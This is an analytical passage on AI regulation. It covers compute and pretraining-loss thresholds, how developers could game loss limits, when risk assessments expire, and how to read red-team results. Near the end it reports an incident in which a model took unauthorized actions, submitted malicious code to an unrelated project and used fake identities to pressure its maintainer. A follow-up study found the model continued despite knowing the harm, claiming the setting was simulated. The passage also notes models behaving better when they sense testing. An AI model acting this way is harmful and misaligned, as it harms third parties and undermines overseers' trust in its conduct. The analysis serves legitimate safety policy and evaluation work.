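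California has a weaker mechanism. SB 53 requires the state to reassess the law's definitions annually, with the first recommendations due by the start of 2027, but the legislature has to pass any change, so the reassessment does not itself update the threshold. Over an 18-month delay between the evidence and the amendment, the compute needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of about 5 if efficiency improves 3-fold a year, or about 32 if it improves 10-fold a year.

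A legislature could instead write a formula into the law, much as some tax brackets rise automatically with inflation. But the formula would need a rate, and that rate would itself be fixed. Suppose lawmakers lowered a 10²⁶ threshold 3-fold a year while efficiency actually improved 10-fold a year. After three years, the threshold would be 37 times too high, which is still much better than the 1,000 times too high it would be if it had never changed.

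Another approach defines the category by comparison with the best current models. The EU Act does this in part. It defines "high-impact capabilities" relative to the most advanced models, and a developer whose model was trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP can rebut the presumption of systemic risk by showing that the model is less capable than those. This comparison keeps the category small and never needs an updated number.

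The weakness of a relative definition is that models leave the category without becoming any safer. Suppose a law covered every model within 10 ECI points of the best one. At the frontier's average pace of about 12.5 points a year, today's best model would drop out in less than ten months. If it was dangerous before, it would probably still be dangerous then, and more people may have copies. Relative definitions suit a law about unknown risks at the frontier, where regulators want to see new capabilities first, but they work badly for a law against a specific known harm.

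Thresholds on companies avoid the need to measure models. SB 53's $500 million revenue test is easy to check, gives small developers some certainty, and does not change when training becomes more efficient. It would miss a new company that trains a very capable model before it has many customers. A test based on annual spending on AI research would be better at catching such companies. It would also count spending on compute for experiments and generating data, which the compute of a single training run leaves out. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan considers computing power perhaps the most important resource in AI research because companies use so much of it for these purposes. But with research productivity rising, he thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in a single run.

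California has not fully decided which companies the rules should cover. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), lists this among the design choices the state makes as it begins to apply SB 53, and notes that the law has already inspired similar ones in New York and Illinois. Other states could therefore copy a poor choice made in California.

Capability tests come closest to measuring what lawmakers care about. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation develop a definition based on capabilities relevant to the risks, with a process for updating it. Such tests would catch a distilled model or one trained with unusually little compute. But they can't be run until there is a model to test, and the result depends on how well the tester draws out the model's abilities. A developer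 that wants to avoid regulation has a reason to use weak prompts and few tools. The tests also go out of date, as ARC-AGI-3 did within eight months, so a legal definition would have to specify who is responsible for replacing them.

### Pretraining loss as a limit

On November 22, 2026, two weeks before McCandlish's disclosure, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different measure. He published OpenAI's pretraining losses and suggested that developers use them to set common limits on AI development. Each developer would commit not to go past a limit until it had reached a concrete milestone in its ability to understand and monitor AI behavior. Companies can change voluntary commitments like these faster than a legislature can amend a statute, but a limit based on loss, like a legal threshold, can stop tracking what people are worried about.

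Loss has an advantage over training compute when training methods improve. If a developer can train an equally good base model with a tenth of the operations, the compute count falls by 90% but the loss stays the same. A METR staff member quoted by Mowshowitz prefers loss to compute for this reason, since much of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from efficiency. Pachocki also argued that loss sums up broad ability in one number, does not saturate the way benchmarks do, and is available before reinforcement learning begins. It might also give warning of abilities that nobody has tested yet.

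Kaplan answered on December 4 by publishing Anthropic's losses as well. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

First, loss does not measure what reinforcement learning adds. The table gives the figures that 机器之心 reports from Kaplan's post. The scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

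| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that the two companies' losses can't be compared, because each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units. Within each company, though, models with almost the same loss differ in capability by 10 to 22 points. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was 12 points more capable. Kaplan concludes that loss indicates the least a model can do but gives little information about the most it can do. Setting a safety limit requires knowing the most a model can do.

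Kaplan's second drawback is that developers could easily make their loss look worse. They could change how the learning rate falls at the end of training, add a second training objective, switch to a method that does not predict the next token, or let the format of the test data drift away from that of the training data. Any of these could raise the measured loss without hurting the finished product, and customers would have no reason to object because they do not pay for a low loss. Lowering a capability score is harder, because the developer has to either sell a worse product or lie about it.

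Third, a limit on pretraining alone would push developers toward more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers the riskier stage. They could train a smaller base model much harder on tasks, or move ordinary text prediction into the later stage, where the limit would not apply. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments, and a mistake in how one assigns rewards can teach a model to chase scores or behave badly. As evidence, Kaplan cites Anthropic's automated audits of four models that went through post-training together. The score for misaligned behavior, where lower is better, was 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2.

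That is thin evidence for a general rule. It covers four models from one company, and Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, so its better score could partly reflect good behavior under observation. Kaplan calls the result preliminary. OpenAI, by contrast, found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which removes a means of monitoring them. Kaplan accepts this but expects the models used as monitors to improve too. The case for the third drawback depends on whether monitors would keep up, which is an open question.

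The first drawback is the best supported of the three, and Pachocki had already acknowledged it. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four problems that Pachocki named. Losses are hard to compare across companies, they do not correspond to specific dangers, they miss progress outside pretraining, and nobody knows how low they can go. Larsen and colleagues, who work at the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, do not think the difficulty of comparing losses is serious, because a third party could build a shared set of texts and measure every company's models on it.

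They worry more about gaming, and use a deliberately silly example to show how easy it could be. A model can be extremely capable without ever using the letter Z. If it gives every token containing that letter a probability of zero, −ln(p) is infinite for the first Z in the test text, and so are the average loss and the perplexity. An auditor would notice this at once, but detecting subtler versions might require reading the training code and data, or training the model a little further to recover what the developer had hidden. In some cases, such as when a developer uses a new way of splitting text into tokens, it may be unclear whether the measure has been gamed.

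Larsen and colleagues also expect a compute limit to create an overhang, meaning improvements that companies have found but cannot use yet. If training methods become 3 times as efficient each year, developers could use compute about 1.7 times as efficiently at the end of a six-month limit as at the start. If they become 10 times as efficient each year, the gain would be about 3.2 times. Capability could then jump back toward its old trend, and a company that broke the agreement or stole the methods could make that jump before others. Larsen and colleagues would therefore limit research on training methods too. They also find it plausible that existing base models are good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build smarter systems despite the limit.

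They still support the proposal as it stands, if a reasonable third party decides when a company has reached the limit. They think it would slow development somewhat, and that companies could amend the standard after seeing how developers tried to get around it. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability index measured after post-training, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. Outside evaluators working inside the companies would check the results.

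The two sides of the "speed limit" debate differ mainly on whether an incomplete limit is better than none, which depends on who has to follow it. An imperfect measure can help a few companies gain time if they want to slow down and are willing to let auditors in. But a company can easily raise its own model's loss, and this is a much bigger problem in a statute that also binds unwilling companies. Loss is therefore a poor replacement for compute in law, at least until someone builds the shared test and shows that it is hard to game.

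Evaluators inside companies would also see models that the public cannot. Anthropic's best internal model in November 2026 scored 186.3 on the company's index, 6.9 points above Fable 5.2, the strongest Claude model it had released. A rule that applies only when a company releases a model would come too late to prevent harm the model could do before then, including through its use in AI research.

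### Compute as a first filter

Despite these problems, compute has an advantage over loss and capability tests because a developer knows the figure before training starts. A developer that knows its model will cross the threshold can protect the model's parameters from theft and arrange outside tests while training is under way. Regulators can also check the figure without seeing the model, using purchase records, electricity use and cloud bills, which show roughly how many chips a developer had and for how long. For example, a cluster of 25,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, takes about 12 days to reach 10²⁵ FLOP and 116 days to reach 10²⁶.

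A compute threshold used as a first filter only decides which models get a closer look. It does not have to separate dangerous models from safe ones accurately, as long as a second step does. The EU's rebuttable presumption works roughly this way. If a law instead attaches all its duties directly to the compute count, the threshold has to be much more accurate.

Where the threshold should be depends partly on how much work the thorough review in the second step takes. In an invented example, 100 models exceed 10²⁵ FLOP, and 30 of them also exceed 10²⁶. Reviewing all 100 would find 15 dangerous models, including 10 among the 30 largest by compute. Lowering the threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ would therefore add 70 reviews and find 5 more dangerous models, or one for every 14 additional reviews.

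If a review costs $1 million, finding each additional dangerous model costs $14 million. That is worth paying to avoid $1 billion in damage if the review prevents the damage in at least 1.4% of cases. If crossing the threshold instead brings duties that cost $20 million per model, finding each one costs $280 million, and those duties have to prevent the damage in at least 28% of cases. A low threshold therefore makes sense when crossing it triggers only a cheap review, but may not when it triggers expensive duties. The best reply to the objection that a threshold of 10²⁵ would burden too many developers is that a short form and a capability test cost far less than a full set of audits.

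A lower threshold would go out of date too. If training a model took 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026, a developer could match it with less than 10²⁵ FLOP after about a year and a half if training efficiency improved 3-fold a year, or after about eight months if it improved 10-fold. Distilled models can fall below any threshold high enough to exempt ordinary software companies. A law that uses a compute threshold therefore needs another way to cover the models it misses. The EU AI Act lets the Commission designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP as a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above that threshold. Someone still has to test the smaller models to find out which ones qualify.

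## Dating a risk assessment

Before release, developers themselves do most of the work of judging how dangerous a model is. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes one such process. OpenAI first runs automated tests, having decided in advance which scores would suggest that a model has reached a dangerous level. An internal Safety Advisory Group then reads the results and can conclude that the model has reached that level, that it hasn't, or that it needs deeper study, such as tests by outside experts.

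The framework has two levels, High and Critical. In biology and chemistry, a model is High if it can meaningfully help someone with basic technical training to create a known threat. It is Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole process of creating a biological threat without human intervention. High models need safeguards before release, and Critical models need them during development as well.

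"This model is below High" therefore describes one version of a model, tested with certain tools in a certain month. OpenAI tests with the best tools available and a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, but still treats the result as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what the model may do in real use.

### Why the conclusion expires

A risk assessment can become wrong about the same model when the model gets new tools. A new harness alone sharply raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, and a similar improvement in biology could take a model past a danger level it was well below when assessed. More post-training can have the same effect, and the model sometimes keeps its name. A successor doesn't make the old assessment false, but people who remember it as "this company's models are not dangerous" will apply it to the successor, which nobody had tested.

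How long a conclusion holds also depends on why the developer thought release was safe. If the model could not help an attacker, the conclusion holds until it can, but if the developer was relying on safeguards, it holds only until someone finds a way around them, which can happen without any growth in capability. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that its models' limitations had so far been enough to make them safe to deploy in the areas it tracked. By September 2026, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, so its release had to depend on safeguards.

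These assessments deliberately freeze the baseline. OpenAI measures a model's help to novices against the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) measures a model's help with new biological and chemical weapons relative to a world with only the best AI of 2023. A fixed baseline prevents small increases from adding up unnoticed. If each of ten successive models gave attackers 10% more help than the last, each increase would look harmless when compared only with the previous model, but the tenth model would give them 2.6 times as much help as they had at the start.

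### What makes a developer test again

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, required new tests every three months or whenever "effective compute" had grown fourfold. Effective compute counts better training methods as if they were additional computing. The policy also included a sixfold buffer, so the tests were meant to flag a model while its effective compute would still have to grow sixfold before it became dangerous. A model that narrowly passed one test could therefore grow fourfold before the next and still have to grow by another factor of 1.5 to reach the danger level.

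This design required Anthropic to predict how dangerous abilities rise with compute. In its log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that it could not confidently predict the buffer with its techniques. It had also finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had lacked basic elicitation, such as letting the model reason step by step. In October 2024 Anthropic kept the fourfold trigger, lengthened the three-month interval to six months of accumulated post-training improvements, and replaced the buffer with informal forecasts. It said the shorter interval had pushed its teams to test often instead of testing well.

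That is a fair reason, since a rushed test can miss what a model can do. But when progress is fast, the longer interval leaves an assessment further out of date. At METR's recent doubling time of 3.6 months, time horizons grow 1.8-fold in three months and 3.2-fold in six.

The version in force since July 2026 has no compute trigger. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, describing its models as of a date up to 30 days before publication. The evidence in one report can therefore be seven months old by the time the next comes out. At its average pace, the frontier gains about 7 ECI points in that time. Two other triggers can require an analysis between reports. Anthropic must analyze a model when it releases one that is significantly more capable than any whose risks it has publicly analyzed. It must also publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model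 in internal use could pose significantly greater risks than the models already analyzed, either by acting against its developer's intentions or by automating research.

A new assessment matters only if it leads to action. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally committed to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. It now promises to delay only in certain cases, for instance if it has a clear lead over its competitors. Anthropic argues that if one careful company paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

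OpenAI's triggers have changed too. Its first framework, from December 2023, called for tests whenever effective compute had more than doubled. The 2025 version instead requires tests of every frontier model OpenAI plans to release, any AI agent that substantially extends what AI can do, and any existing model whose conditions of use change significantly, for example because customers can now fine-tune it. It also covers minor updates and distilled models with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". This last trigger works only if OpenAI also tests models that it expects to be harmless.

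In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument about a system's risks. Aviation and nuclear power use safety cases, but OpenAI calls them an "aspirational north star" for AI and doubts that they can be as rigorous there yet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* followed in November. According to a Japanese news report on it, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI now requires a review of both a model and its safeguards before the model moves from research to staff use, and again before release.

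The first of these reviews is needed because a rule that applied only before release would never have covered the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in in July, a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release. Giving staff a model to use also changes the risk without changing the model, because the model gains access to the internet and to the company's messages and source code.

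The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has several triggers for updating a risk report. Signatories have to update the report on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets the code, says OpenAI will skip the update if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if a more capable model is less than a month away, or if it considers the model similarly safe or safer. OpenAI will update sooner if further post-training materially changes what the model can do, if new uses raise the risk, or after a serious incident. It also records the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting the risk "may no longer hold", which in effect gives the assessment an expiry condition.

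The code also asks developers to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached, and to explain their assumptions. A developer that answers properly can't silently assume that capability will stay fixed. OpenAI's public framework describes its tiers but gives no such dates. It only summarizes the document the code requires, so regulators may have seen estimates that the public has not.

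| Rules | Time | Compute | Measured capability | Stage or conditions of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Every 3 months | Every 4-fold increase | No separate trigger | No separate trigger |
| Anthropic, 2024 | 6 months of post-training improvements | Every 4-fold increase | No separate trigger | No separate trigger |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Every 3 to 6 months | None | Significantly more capable or riskier than models already analyzed | Public release or internal use, combined with the capability trigger |
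| OpenAI, 2025 | None | None | Unexpected gains, or an agent that extends the frontier | Release of a frontier model, or a major change in how people can use one |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | None | None | No separate trigger | Before staff use and before release |
| EU Code of Practice | Every 6 months for the most capable models | Optional, for lighter tests | Material change in capability | Before release, and when new uses raise the risk |

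Calendar triggers don't account for jumps in capability between two dates, compute triggers for new tools, or stage reviews for anything that happens to a model after it passes. Capability triggers follow the danger most closely, but they depend on someone continuing to run tests. A sound policy therefore needs at least one date trigger and one event trigger, and has to apply whichever comes first.

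### Four results on biological risk

Research on whether AI could help someone make a biological weapon shows how much the date of a finding matters. In January 2024 the think tank RAND published *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, by Mouton, Lucas and Guest. In the main experiment, twelve teams of up to three people played attackers and wrote plans. Each of four scenarios went to three teams, one with only the internet and two that also had a language model. Each member could spend up to 80 hours over seven weeks. Experts scored the plans and found no statistically significant difference between teams with and without a model.

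The result is good evidence that the models of 2023 did not give planners an overwhelming advantage, but much weaker evidence that they gave none. With four teams in one group and eight in the other, the true difference would have to be almost two standard deviations for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The teams also only wrote plans, so the study could not show whether a model helps with laboratory work, and it could not show anything about later models.

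Fifteen months later, Götting, Medeiros and colleagues (2025) published the *Virology Capabilities Test*, 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions matched to their specialties. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and did better than 94% of the experts. This result does not overturn RAND's, because RAND had measured people's plans rather than a model's answers. But by April 2025, nobody could cite the RAND study as evidence that leading models lacked expert knowledge.

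The following month, Anthropic was about to release Claude Opus 4. In one of its trials, people drafting a plan scored 25% on average with the internet alone and 63% with the model's help. Anthropic had not established that the model crossed its danger level, but it could no longer rule that out as it had for earlier models, so it released Opus 4 with stronger protections, known as ASL-3. These include separate AI systems that screen for dangerous requests and answers, rewards for people who find ways around the screening, and tighter security against theft of the model.

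The model had been considered safe because nobody had shown that it was dangerous, but from May 2025 Anthropic applied the protections because it could not show that the model was safe. OpenAI describes the same practice in its 2026 governance framework, which treats a model as having crossed a threshold if OpenAI cannot rule that out.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, which appeared in February 2026, provided the best evidence on laboratory work. Between June and August 2025, researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models. The participants attempted tasks that together modeled a demanding virology procedure. In the group with language models, 5.2% completed the procedure, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group (p = 0.759).

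Those percentages are 4 people out of 77 and 5 out of 76. A simple 95% interval for the effect of AI runs from about 9 percentage points worse to 6 points better. A 6-point improvement would nearly double the success rate, so the trial did not rule out a meaningful effect on completing the procedure. When almost everyone fails, the completion rate is also a poor measure of whether one group came closer to finishing than the other.

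The other results suggest a modest benefit. The group with AI succeeded more often on four of the five tasks, and the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants with AI also probably got further through the intermediate steps.

The trial is strong evidence that a virology exam does not directly measure danger. Models that outscored experts on exam questions did not turn novices into competent laboratory workers within a few weeks. The trial is weaker evidence about people who already have training, who may be better at recognizing a wrong answer, and it provides no direct evidence about the models of late 2026. Its title includes the date of the models, as does the title of METR's first developer trial.

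Developers can't wait for a trial like this before each decision, because it took a summer to run and about six more months to be published. A practical alternative is to use quick tests to decide when to reassess the risk, and occasional laboratory trials to check how reliable the quick tests are.

### Calculating an expiry date

Suppose a developer has a test on which a score of 80 would mean that a model is dangerous without new safeguards. Its best model scores 55, scores have been rising by 5 to 10 points a quarter, and preparing the safeguards takes one quarter. The latest safe time to reassess is

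time = (danger level − current score) / growth per quarter − preparation time

At 10 points a quarter, scores reach 80 in 2.5 quarters. Subtracting one quarter for preparation leaves 1.5 quarters, or four and a half months. At 5 points a quarter, the same calculation gives 4 quarters. The developer should use the shorter time, because reassessing too early requires an extra round of tests, but reassessing too late could leave a dangerous model without protection. If it tested on December 1, 2026, the assessment expires in mid-April 2027.

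A fixed six-month interval would be too long here. After two quarters of fast growth, the score would be 75 and would reach the danger level in another half a quarter, but safeguards would still be a full quarter away. The time also runs from the date of the tests, so if the developer takes a month to publish, readers have only about three and a half months left.

The growth rate has to match the thing assessed. A rate of 5 to 10 points a quarter describes a series of new models, so it suits a company that assesses "our models". A hospital that has bought one fixed version needs a lower rate, because a model that the developer no longer trains may gain only 2 points a quarter as people build better tools around it. At that rate, the assessment would hold for 11.5 quarters.

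### Noise, saturation and jumps

The calculation looks more exact than it is. Suppose the developer estimated growth from two tests a quarter apart, with scores of 48 and 55, and each score could be off by 4 points either way. If the errors are independent, the growth of 7 points could be off by almost 6, so the true rate might be anywhere from about 1 to 13. At 13 points a quarter, the assessment would last less than one quarter instead of 1.5. More test questions and repeated runs would narrow the range, but they can't remove doubt about where the danger level is. If 75 is already dangerous, growth of 10 points a quarter leaves one quarter.

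Saturated tests can make an assessment seem permanent. If errors in the answer key limit even a perfect model to a score of 75, no model will ever reach a warning threshold of 80. A test can also become too easy to distinguish a dangerous model from a good one. Anthropic faced a version of this problem in February 2026 with its threshold for automating AI research. It concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but added that it was becoming harder and more subjective to rule out a crossing. It responded by writing a sabotage risk report for every new model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model had crossed the threshold.

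Measuring the rate of progress is no easier. One of Anthropic's criteria for the same threshold is that AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because AI is doing the research. METR puts the recent speed-up in Anthropic's models at 1.3 to 3 times, a range too wide to show whether the speed has doubled.

Sudden gains are the most serious problem, because the formula assumes steady growth. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 23 points higher on the Remote Labor Index than its predecessor, and Astra gained 36 points on ARC-AGI-3 from a change of harness. In the example, the first gain would use up nearly all of the 25-point margin, and the second would exceed it. Neither benchmark measures danger, but scores on tests of dangerous abilities could also jump suddenly. The date should therefore be the latest time to reassess, and a new model, a major new tool or a surprising result on any related test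 should prompt an earlier reassessment.

### Do margins delay useful models?

Critics can object that a safety margin holds back a useful model because of abilities it lacks and may never have. Delay does harm if the model could help doctors or find software flaws before criminals do. The evidence for a margin can also be poor. Anthropic dropped its sixfold buffer because nobody could say whether six was the right number, and the laboratory trial found only a modest benefit from the generation of models that prompted the company's stronger protections.

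The objection is strongest against margins that block a release automatically, but most of the margins described here don't do that. OpenAI starts building safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a level, before it formally decides that the model has. Anthropic's caution in May 2025 did not stop it from releasing Opus 4. It affected users instead, since any screening system will sometimes block a legitimate biologist.

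The expiry date is an even smaller commitment, because it only requires the developer to test again. The forecast determines when to run the test, and the developer acts on the result. If growth turns out to be 5 points a quarter, the model in the example scores 62.5 on the second test. Even if the developer still allows for growth of 10 points a quarter, it can wait a little over two months before testing again. If the model scores 70, growth of 10 points a quarter would bring it to the danger level in one quarter. The safeguards take that long to prepare, so work on them has to start at once.

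Competition complicates this, because a company that keeps its margin may lose customers to one that does not. OpenAI's framework allows it to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without similar safeguards, but only if this would not meaningfully raise the overall risk. OpenAI must also announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer. These conditions limit a race to the bottom, although OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them.

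The objection is hardest to answer when a developer publishes a model's parameters, because it can't take them back or add safeguards to other people's copies. A second test would come too late to help, so the margin has to cover everything that users might add over the model's useful life. If a model scores 55 and better tools add 2 points a quarter, it reaches 79 after three years, just below the danger level. At 3 points a quarter, it reaches 91. Nobody can reliably forecast which rate will occur, so a developer that refuses to publish may be withholding a model that would never have become dangerous. The developer can reduce the uncertainty by first offering the model through its own servers for several months and measuring how much outside tools improve it.

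## Interpreting red-team findings

Much of the evidence in a risk assessment comes from red teams, which try to make a system do harmful or forbidden things. A red team's results depend on the model version, the elicitation methods, and the team's skill and available time.

A model's name often doesn't identify which version was tested. The US standards agency NIST found that DeepSeek's R1 solved 16.7% of the hacking challenges in a benchmark called Cybench, while a later update, R1-0528, solved 35.5%. Some problems also appear only in long use. Anthropic reviewed Claude Mythos Preview for 24 hours before letting staff use it widely as an agent. The most worrying behavior appeared only afterwards, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*.

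A red team's success proves that something is possible, but a team may find nothing only because it missed it. The result depends on skill in reading the records as well as in running the tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests for cases in which the company's models had gained access to real systems. The search found three. In August the company discovered transcripts that the search had missed, including a fourth case that had gone unnoticed since January.

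Red-team reports often mix three kinds of findings, which go out of date in different ways. Capability findings cover what a model can do, such as breaking into a test network. Conduct findings cover what it tends to do when nobody has asked it to misbehave. Safeguard findings cover how well refusals, filters and monitoring held up against attempts to bypass them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, considers it much harder to establish whether a model will misbehave than to test what it can do.

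### What a model can do

AISI's hacking tests show how quickly a capability finding can go out of date. Throughout 2024, no model could complete any of the institute's expert-level challenges. By April 2026, Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of them, according to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026).

The institute also uses cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model attacks in many connected steps. One, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average, while Mythos Preview averaged 22 and finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. Forkast reported that leading American models averaged 28.5 steps by July 2026. These networks are small and undefended, and the model starts with access to them, so the results do not show that a model could break into a well-protected company.

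UK AISI estimates a trend by calculating a time horizon like METR's, but for hacking tasks and at an 80% success rate. Its paper *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 a horizon of 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that horizons were doubling every eight months. Three months later, it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months. Two newer models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then did substantially better than either trend predicted.

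An analyst can use a doubling time to estimate how long a "cannot" will last:

months left = doubling time × log₂(task length / current horizon)

An eight-hour task is 30 times as long as a 16-minute one, or 4.9 doublings. From Sonnet 4.5's release in September 2025, the formula gives 39 months at the slower rate and 23 at the faster one. Only about eight months after that release, AISI reported that Mythos Preview had completed all six of the institute's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. Sonnet 4.5 may not have been the best model at hacking when it came out, which would explain part of the error. The long end of the scale also rests on those six tasks, and the institute had timed people on few of them.

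A red-team finding that a model cannot do something soon goes out of date, so it is best read as a statement about the tested models on the test date. The finding holds for longer when the obstacle lies outside the model. For example, an AI system can't reach a computer over the internet if the computer has no connection, however capable the system becomes.

### Higher scores from the same model

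Hacking scores can rise without a new model if the existing one is allowed more tokens. AISI limits each task in its time-horizon tests to 2.5 million tokens, which it says understates what the models can do. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt with the limit, and all six on every attempt without it.

On the cyber ranges, the institute allows up to 100 million tokens and expects that even more would help. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 and found that performance rises log-linearly with inference compute, with no sign of leveling off. This means each tenfold increase in compute adds about the same number of steps. For example, if a model completes 8 steps with 1 million tokens and 12 with 10 million, it should complete about 16 with 100 million. The number of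 steps means little without the token budget, but test reports, like academic papers, often omit such settings.

A low limit is still useful for measuring how fast hacking ability is growing, because a fixed setup lets AISI compare models from different years. With no limit, recent models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon for them. Judging how much damage a model could do today requires the result with the largest budget and the best tools an attacker could afford. That result will also become relevant to poorer attackers, because the price of reaching a given score keeps falling.

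Developers can also improve a model between tests without giving it a new name. After its first report on Mythos Preview, AISI received a newer checkpoint of the model, a version saved later in training. The newer checkpoint finished The Last Ones, one of AISI's two ranges, in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 for the earlier one. It was also the first to finish the other range, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

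### When "it can" does not carry over

When a red team finds that a model can do something, that finding is usually a lower bound on what the same developer's successor models can do. For instance, Claude Opus 5.5 matched or beat both Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 on every hacking evaluation in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). A newer model from another developer can be weaker. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, averaged 17 steps on The Last Ones, five fewer than Mythos Preview managed in April. A cheaper model in the same family may also fall short of an older flagship.

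A developer can also lower a dangerous ability on purpose. In October 2026, Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro after removing material about cyberattacks from its training data. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model scored 33%.

K3.1 Pro is thus an exception only when compared with a version that kept the data. Removing the data lowered its score by 9.5 points, but it still scored 48 points higher than its predecessor. Someone who heard only that Moonshot had cut the model's hacking skills might conclude that it was safer than K3, when it was much better at hacking. Moonshot published the model's parameters in November, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), so other people can train it further and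 could raise its score above 81%.

Still, the case shows that analysts shouldn't forecast dangerous abilities simply by extrapolating the growth in general ability. The two could diverge if more developers remove such material. Before assuming that a new model has a dangerous ability found in an older one, an analyst should check what the developer changed and, if possible, rerun the test.

### What a model tends to do

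Conduct can get better or worse from one model to the next, so an old finding does not even provide a lower bound on a newer model's misconduct. The best-documented example began with an accident during UK AISI's own tests. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking challenge with seven models in July 2026. In 10 runs, a model took unauthorized action against real people or organizations on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

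In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an open-source software project unrelated to the test, then used fake identities to pressure the maintainer to accept it. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

AISI had turned on internet access and turned off the developers' hacking filters to measure the models' full abilities. Some runs also had faulty instructions that made the task look impossible by permitted means, although the model misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions too. AISI measures AI progress, but it made a version of the frozen capability assumption when it designed the test. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and it admits that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced".

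*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), published in October, describes AISI's study of why this had happened. The researchers summarized the record of the worst run up to the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the code, and let models continue from the summary. Software with no internet access produced the responses to the models' actions, so nothing the models did could reach anyone. The researchers included in the summary as many as 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test. They also asked the models directly whether continuing would harm someone.

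With about four of these statements, Mythos 5 usually answered correctly that the attack was harmful and outside its task. When it resumed the task, it continued the attack anyway, including in all 25 runs with 16 statements. After the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. All of the six other models in the main comparison except Opus 5.5 also frequently continued in situations where they said, when asked, that doing so would harm real people. Asking a model what it considers acceptable is therefore a poor substitute for watching it work.

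Mythos 5 often justified itself by claiming that the maintainer was part of the simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument the model made for this claim. In 12% of its answers, the model treated the 2026 date as a sign that its surroundings were fake, although it really was 2026. Since the errors always favored continuing the task, the researchers suspect "motivated reasoning", perhaps because training had rewarded models for completing tasks. They didn't have enough information about Anthropic's training to confirm this.

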